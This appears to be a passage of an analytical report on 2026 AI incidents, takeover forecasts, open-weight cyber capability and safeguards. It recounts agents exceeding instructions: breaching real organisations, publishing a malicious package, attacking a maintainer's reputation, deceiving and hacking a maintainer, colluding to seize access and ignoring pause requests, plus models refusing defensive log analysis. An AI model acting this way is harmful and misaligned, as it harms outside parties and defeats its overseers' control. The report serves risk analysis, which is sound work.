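A developer can also cause an attack by setting up a test incorrectly. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, some dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and it ran on 15 systems.

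People contributed to the harm here partly through how they configured the test. If a test tells a model to attack a network and the model can reach real networks, it may do roughly what the test asks but to the wrong victim. Training a model to be more obedient won't fix that. An effective remedy is for someone to check what the test environment can reach before starting it. The breaches went back to April, which suggests that the developer also wasn't checking closely enough afterwards.

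Smaller harms can come from agents that ordinary people run at home. In February 2026, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, popular software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the change because the project wanted contributions from people. The agent then published an article that attacked him personally and accused him of prejudice. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously and denied telling it to write the article.

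Outsiders can't easily check that denial. An owner who had ordered the attack would have every reason to deny it too, and a person can type an instruction privately and then blame the agent. But even if the denial is true, the owner had given the agent a combative personality and the means to publish under its own name, and had not read the article before it appeared. Requiring approval for each post would have prevented this one. The attack damaged one man's reputation, so the case matters mainly because almost anyone can set up an agent like this.

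### How often agents exceed their instructions

Incidents show that agents can take unsanctioned actions, but not how often they do. Britain's AISI has measured this in tests. In one set of 122 runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on live systems. They occurred in 10 runs, or about 8% (95% confidence interval roughly 4% to 15%). Those 10 runs averaged nearly two such actions each, which suggests that an agent that has exceeded its instructions once may well do so again.

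In September 2026 AISI reported another test of AI agents, this time in a fully simulated environment. According to The Next Web, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In such an attack, the agent tampers with programs that other people rely on. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off during the test.

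These rates don't apply to the public version of Astra, which has those classifiers and further monitoring. They also depend on the scenario, since a test that makes an out-of-scope attack tempting will produce more of them. Comparing the two models is more informative than either rate alone. Astra completed such attacks more than four times as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test doesn't separate how often a model tries from how often it succeeds, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have tried just as often and failed more.

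Rare behaviour becomes likely when a developer runs many agents. If each run independently had a 6.3% chance of such an attack, the chance of at least one attack in ten runs would be about 48%. If each run had a 29.2% chance, it would be about 97%. A developer that runs thousands of agents with similar settings should therefore plan for the attack to happen.

*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports on an AISI test that the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in a lecture. A Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, to complete a challenge. The person who maintained the affected software was an obstacle, and the agent lied to them, invented a user who supported its request, and got into the maintainer's email account.

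This is a journalist's summary of a speaker's summary, so the details may have changed. If it is accurate, the agent's behaviour towards the maintainer in the AISI test was worse in kind than most of what happened in July, because the agent deceived a person whose job was to say no. Most of the deception the agents planned at Hugging Face was meant for an automated scorer.

### Whether the breach resembled an attempted takeover

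Christiano used both cases in three talks in Toronto. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) gives the dates as 9–11 November 2026. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, later led safety work at the US government's AI centre, and now runs the Alignment Research Center. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke for himself in the talks.

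Christiano said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He means "takeover" in much the same sense as Baum, with AI systems running the world and people unable to stop them. He stressed that no quantitative model or comparable past event can supply a probability, so any number is a personal opinion. In his opinion, the chance of takeover would be about even if people built AI as fast and as easily as possible.

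His argument starts with training, where developers reward models for high scores. The resulting models pursue high scores, and some cheat, lie or manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Podcast host Rob Wiblin wrote in his summary for the published lectures that the Hugging Face breach followed "almost the same arc" as a takeover attempt would. It lacked two main escalations: the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome, and they did not aim to take over completely.

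Much of the incident fits this description. Agents that people had meant to keep apart formed a group and divided the work among themselves. They gathered passwords and computing resources, broke into an outside company and then gained control of machines belonging to their own developer. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and information because these might be useful to the group. This finding is the most favourable to Christiano. It shows how a system with a trivial goal, such as a test score, can start to seek power, because access to more machines helps with nearly any goal.

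A sceptic can reply that the missing escalations are nearly all of what defines a takeover. A student who breaks into a school at night to find out how an exam will be marked gets hold of a key, searches the offices and copies some papers, much as a spy would. His burglary is a good reason to change the locks, but it is almost no evidence about whether he wants to overthrow the government. The agents were likewise trying to pass a test, and they spent days attacking a company for information that could not have improved their scores.

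The circumstances also made misbehaviour unusually likely. OpenAI had removed safeguards, used a model trained to be persistent and told it to hack, sometimes when no solution existed. The agents coordinated clumsily, blocking one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. Activity fell most when many runs simply ended, and an ordinary response by Hugging Face's staff shut out the rest.

This sceptical reading is persuasive about July 2026. The agents were not trying to take over anything, and calling the episode a near miss for civilisation would be wrong. The reading is less persuasive as a prediction, because several of its reassuring facts could change without any new discovery. In the AISI test, an agent already seems to have treated a person as an obstacle, which is one of the two missing escalations. Developers want to fix clumsy coordination because they sell agents that work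 in teams. And a company under pressure may again run a persistent model without enough monitoring.

Christiano's numbers, however, also depend on the claim that *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at almost everything, could arrive within a year, and the breach does little to support that claim. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk of a takeover over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and he saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. If all of the takeover risk came from superintelligence, a 10% risk would imply that a superintelligent system, once built, has about a 30% chance of taking over. Someone who agrees with Christiano about everything else but sees only a 3% chance of superintelligence within a year would put the takeover risk at about 1%.

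His case for such fast progress rests mostly on mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he pointed to a surge of mathematical results by AI in October 2026, which he thinks surpassed the previous decade. He suggested that research on AI itself might speed up in the same way, though he acknowledged that it is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power. The comparison may not hold, because a proof can be checked on a computer, while an experiment on a large new model may take weeks of expensive machine time.

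He also argued that a hostile system could be harder to switch off than people expect. In a passage quoted by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said such a system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against one another. The public might not know whether AI, a government or a technology company was to blame for an emergency. The July breach caused similar confusion on a small scale, though unintentionally. For four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI was a worried Hugging Face customer, unaware that it was also the source of the attack.

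### The official judgement on loss of control

The February 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The panel judged that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities to cause this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It also noted that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

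The panel publishes a full edition about once a year, so the February edition is probably still its latest full assessment. The panel wrote it before the summer's incidents, so it is best read as a judgement about the models of late 2025.

The Hugging Face breach was not a loss of control by the panel's definition, because people regained control. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. The breach may well meet part of SB 53's definition, which covers a model that evades its developer's control, but the harm was far too small to count as catastrophic.

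OpenAI now describes the danger more strongly than the panel did. In August the company called the incident a "warning shot" and said today's models are capable enough to make loss-of-control incidents possible. It may be using "loss of control" more loosely than the panel, to mean any episode in which agents escape supervision for a while. Still, its evidence weakens one of the panel's reasons for reassurance, because agents have now sustained an intrusion into another company for days without human help.

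The other reason for reassurance, that people could still regain control, has held up better. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and each agent's work ended when its run did. If a model copied itself to machines that its developer could not switch off, the panel's judgement would need a fundamental revision.

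## How quickly dangerous capability reaches more people

The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so the company could shut them down once it knew about them. No developer can do that with an *open-weight model*, whose files anyone can download, run and modify. A limit on what AI can do for attackers therefore disappears in two stages. First, the best closed models, which people can use only through services their developers control, become able to do a task that AI could not do before. Some months later, an open-weight model can do it too.

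### When a month-long task comes within reach

AI time horizons, the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, have grown roughly exponentially. METR's January 2026 analysis put the doubling time at 89 days (about three months) since 2024, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025. AISI's February estimate for cyber tasks, 4.7 months, lies between the two. Four months is a reasonable middle value.

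METR's chart reached about 16 hours in May 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings still needed was

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4

At four months each, they would take about 14 months, until the middle of 2027.

This calculation assumes that the 16-hour figure is accurate, although METR's current tasks can't reliably measure beyond that length. It also assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that a 50% success rate is enough, and that an attack resembles the mostly well-specified software tasks METR uses.

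The last assumption greatly affects the answer. 4o4 AI relays Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's summary of a study of offensive security tasks, in which the best models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.2 hours. That horizon is much shorter than METR's. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. Its 80% row uses METR's corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was six times its 80% horizon.

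| Assumptions | Doublings needed | Months to reach 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at the start, 4 months per doubling | 3.4 | 14 |
| 16 hours at the start, 89 days per doubling | 3.4 | 10 |
| 16 hours at the start, 7 months per doubling | 3.4 | 24 |
| 80% success instead of 50%, 4 months per doubling | 6.0 | 24 |
| Security tasks, 3.2 hours at the start, 4.7 months per doubling | 5.7 | 27 |

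These dates run from early 2027 to the middle of 2028. A long pause in training would push them all back, and none applies to physical work. But a developer whose safety case depends on models being unable to sustain a month of skilled computer work will probably need a different case within about two years.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch estimates that open-weight models generally lag the best closed ones by about four months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also describes the lag as only several months.

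The best measurement for hacking is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which finds that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The higher figure comes from The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI treats this result as the weaker evidence because it had so few ranges to test on.

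The gap can be even shorter for some kinds of work. Kimi 2.5, another Chinese model, came out in late January 2026. In an independent evaluation described by Lawfare, it was competitive with closed models from the previous November and December on structured security tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

Open models are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far as the others, but an attacker who can retry unnoticed could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one attempt with Opus.

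All of these comparisons are between open models and closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will make the same jump.

### A forecast for Christmas

In October 2026, computer scientist Stephen Casper said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that open systems stay about six months behind closed ones. He thought an open model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore appear "by around Christmas". Mythos 5 dates from June, so AISI's figure for the lag would put its open equivalent between October 2026 and January 2027.

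Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the strongest candidate with a detailed public test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks in August to strengthen the safeguards.

Irregular then tested the released version on 13 long attack scenarios. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Because it completed only three, its average success rate was at most 23%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of attempts on ten scenarios from the same benchmark, so GLM-5.3 is probably less capable, unless its 13 scenarios were harder.

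In a separate test of GLM-5.3's ability to find planted flaws, code it had memorized from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Scores on such tests may therefore overstate its ability.

The gap was smaller in another test. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that a DeepSeek model completed 73% of tasks on two simulated corporate networks built by Vals, a testing company, compared with 81% for OpenAI's restricted cyber model, Daybreak. The test had only two scenarios and both models scored well, so it may not have been hard enough to separate them.

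Lambert (2026) goes further in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, claiming that GLM-5.3 passed Mythos Preview "by all measures". Even if he is right, his comparison is with the April model, not Mythos 5. Casper named a demanding target, since GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones, just ahead of Mythos 5, in The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

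As of early December, his forecast looks about right for some tasks and slightly early for the longest attacks. Being only a few months early would make little difference to anyone trying to secure a hospital. With the same lag of 4 to 7 months, an open equivalent of GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, would appear between January and April 2027.

### Which models a first disaster would involve

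Casper gave his forecast while discussing a study he co-wrote for the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School. The study is a *pre-mortem*, in which he and his co-authors imagine that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack has already happened and work out how it came about. They define "major" by the same casualty and damage figures as SB 53.

They conclude that such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. This excludes only well-protected closed models, so the finding is less specific than it sounds. If they are right, the most careful developers are unlikely to supply the model used in the first disaster, which limits what rules followed only by those developers can achieve.

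Casper says there are credible risks "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is more confident about hacking than about biological and chemical attacks, where researchers publish less and there has been no major AI-enabled incident to learn from.

The study is about terrorism, so it doesn't cover harm that nobody ordered. The Hugging Face breach came from a testing programme at a leading developer, which had deliberately reduced the safeguards.

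### Limiting who can use a capable model

A developer that controls access to its model can train it to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers on what users type and what the model produces, and review accounts and ban some of them. It can also limit the riskiest abilities to customers it has vetted, as OpenAI does by offering Daybreak only to trusted partners.

Layered safeguards are valuable because an attacker has to get past all of them. If three layers each let through 10% of harmful requests, and their failures were independent, only 0.1% would get past all three. Real failures are less independent, because a request that gets past one layer may be more likely to get past the next. A second layer is still worth having. In SecureBio's test of an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, it fully made up for the model's weak refusal training.

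Casper considers the full set of safeguards quite strong compared with known attacks, though not perfect. But on 18 November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, reported that its investigators had got workable plans for terrorism out of four chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* says the plans included bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid.

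Both assessments could be correct. Developers have built their strongest safeguards against biological weapons and, more recently, hacking, with much less protection against conventional violence. An attacker who has a plan must also still find the materials and carry it out.

Most of these layers disappear when someone downloads a model. The developer can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it, and AISI points out that this loss is permanent. Refusal training comes with the download, but users can often reverse it easily. Casper says Hugging Face hosts about 15,000 models that people have altered to never refuse. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is more promising for open models, because the user never receives the knowledge, but it also makes the model less useful to legitimate virologists.

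*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) sensibly concludes that an open model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The open model's developer has to consider the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it after further training, rather than how it behaves at release.

Lack of hardware still keeps dangerous capability from some people. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that running a model locally takes enough computing power to restrict many users to small, weaker models. This is much less of an obstacle for a criminal group that can rent servers than for one person with a laptop.

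### What the release multiplier implies

Anterola and colleagues try to put numbers on these differences with their release multiplier, which is 1 for ordinary public access. They break it down as

s = A × C × T × D + L

where A is attackers' access to the model, C is how much of its ability they can use, T is how much work they can get out of it, D is how often they escape detection, and L is leakage, for instance through theft of the model.

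Suppose vetting keeps out 90% of attackers, refusals and usage limits each halve what the rest can do, and monitoring misses 40% of them. The product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%, whereas vetting, the strongest layer, would leave 10% on its own. If leakage adds another 0.1%, the multiplier is 1.1%. But because leakage is added to the product, 5% leakage would keep the total at 5% or more, however good the vetting was.

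The table applies their multipliers to $67.9 billion, their estimate of the yearly harm that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add under public access.

| Release | Multiplier, from the least to the most skilled attackers | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 for all | $135.8 billion |
| Ordinary public access | 1 for all | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.60 to 0.45 | $39.3 billion |
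| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.090 | $0.32 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of the public level. On these numbers, vetted access reduces exposure enough, but safety filters fall far short.

However, Anterola and colleagues chose the multipliers themselves, cite no source for them and describe them as targets for an audit. Their finding that vetted access is enough follows almost directly from the low values they gave vetted access, so it isn't evidence that any company's vetting works. If Casper is right about how well a full set of safeguards performs, 0.60 to 0.45 is far too pessimistic for a well-protected public model.

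The 1.5% also depends on their estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. If the cost were $100 billion, the target would be about 7%, and at $1 trillion it would be about 0.7%. The $1 billion is a yearly worldwide total, not the damage from a single disaster.

The table also leaves out time. Suppose a developer restricts a model to vetted customers, and an open equivalent appears six months later. On these numbers, the restriction avoids about $34 billion of harm in those six months and almost nothing after that. Any lasting benefit depends on what defenders do during the delay.

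### Defenders, patches and slow adopters

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, but Anterola and colleagues' headline figure does not account for this. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the harm from low-skill attacks, total harm would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. If it cancelled all of it, about $18 billion in harm from more skilled attackers would remain, and the target for access would loosen from 1.5% to about 5.5%.

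Open models also help defenders, partly because the safeguards on commercial models can block defensive work. After the July breach, Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to read the material because it contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with their own copy of GLM-5.2, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

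Software makers can patch the flaws that AI finds, which makes those flaws useless to attackers once every potential victim has installed the patch. In early October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public evidence of greater harm. He argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April.

A rush of critical flaw disclosures that people called "Black October" followed, along with reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. Lambert mostly stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He now expects an expensive period of upheaval that people will muddle through. That seems a fair reading of the disclosures, because publishing a flaw puts users at greater risk until they install the fix, which then makes them safer.

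Some repairs also take much longer than others. In early December, thezvi reported that American security agencies and companies including Google and Microsoft were urging a rapid move to new encryption after recent advances in codebreaking. A browser can update itself overnight, but replacing the encryption in banks, factories and government archives is a far larger job, and a lag of 4 to 7 months may be too short to finish it.

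Attackers may also be slow to adopt new technology. Terrorist groups that experiment with it risk surveillance and infiltration, according to the account of the CSIS study in Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026). Homeland Security Newswire's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* finds limited evidence that AI has significantly improved what terrorists can do.

Although adoption has been slow, interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram indicate that the group has used leading AI systems since 2023, including to make bombs more lethal and to study failed attacks. One former commander said, "Trial and error can kill you." Homeland Security Newswire, which published this account, acknowledges that such uses have not yet been catastrophic.

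Criminal hackers adopt AI faster, because they already work with software and can make money from it immediately. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that they were discussing GLM-5.2 on Russian-language forums in the month it came out. Slow adoption is therefore more reassuring about bombs and biological weapons than about cyberattacks.

### Estimates for the next few years

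The best-known numbers come from Saeri and colleagues' expert survey. The experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons, cyberattacks and other mass harm, assuming companies and governments stay on their current course. Axios reports that 18 of the 24 risks in the survey had a probability of 10% or more. The experts thought mitigation could make the harms less severe, but the probabilities stayed above 10%.

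These figures are the probabilities that the experts assigned to the survey's top level of severity. They are opinions rather than observed frequencies, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened. They can't be added together, because the same disaster could belong to several of the 24 categories. Spread evenly over five years, a 21% chance is about 4.6% a year. If capabilities keep growing and reaching more people, more of the risk probably falls towards 2030.

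Christiano personally puts the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer 10% than 1%. His estimate is more alarming than the survey because a takeover is worse than most of the outcomes the experts were rating. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, though one of them used a far higher death toll as its threshold. Researchers who study terrorism mostly give no number and expect gradual change.

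None of these estimates uses the state laws' thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If the survey's figures for deaths and financial losses are right, the chance of at least that much harm should be higher, because an event that kills a million people also passes the 50-casualty threshold, and smaller disasters are usually more common.
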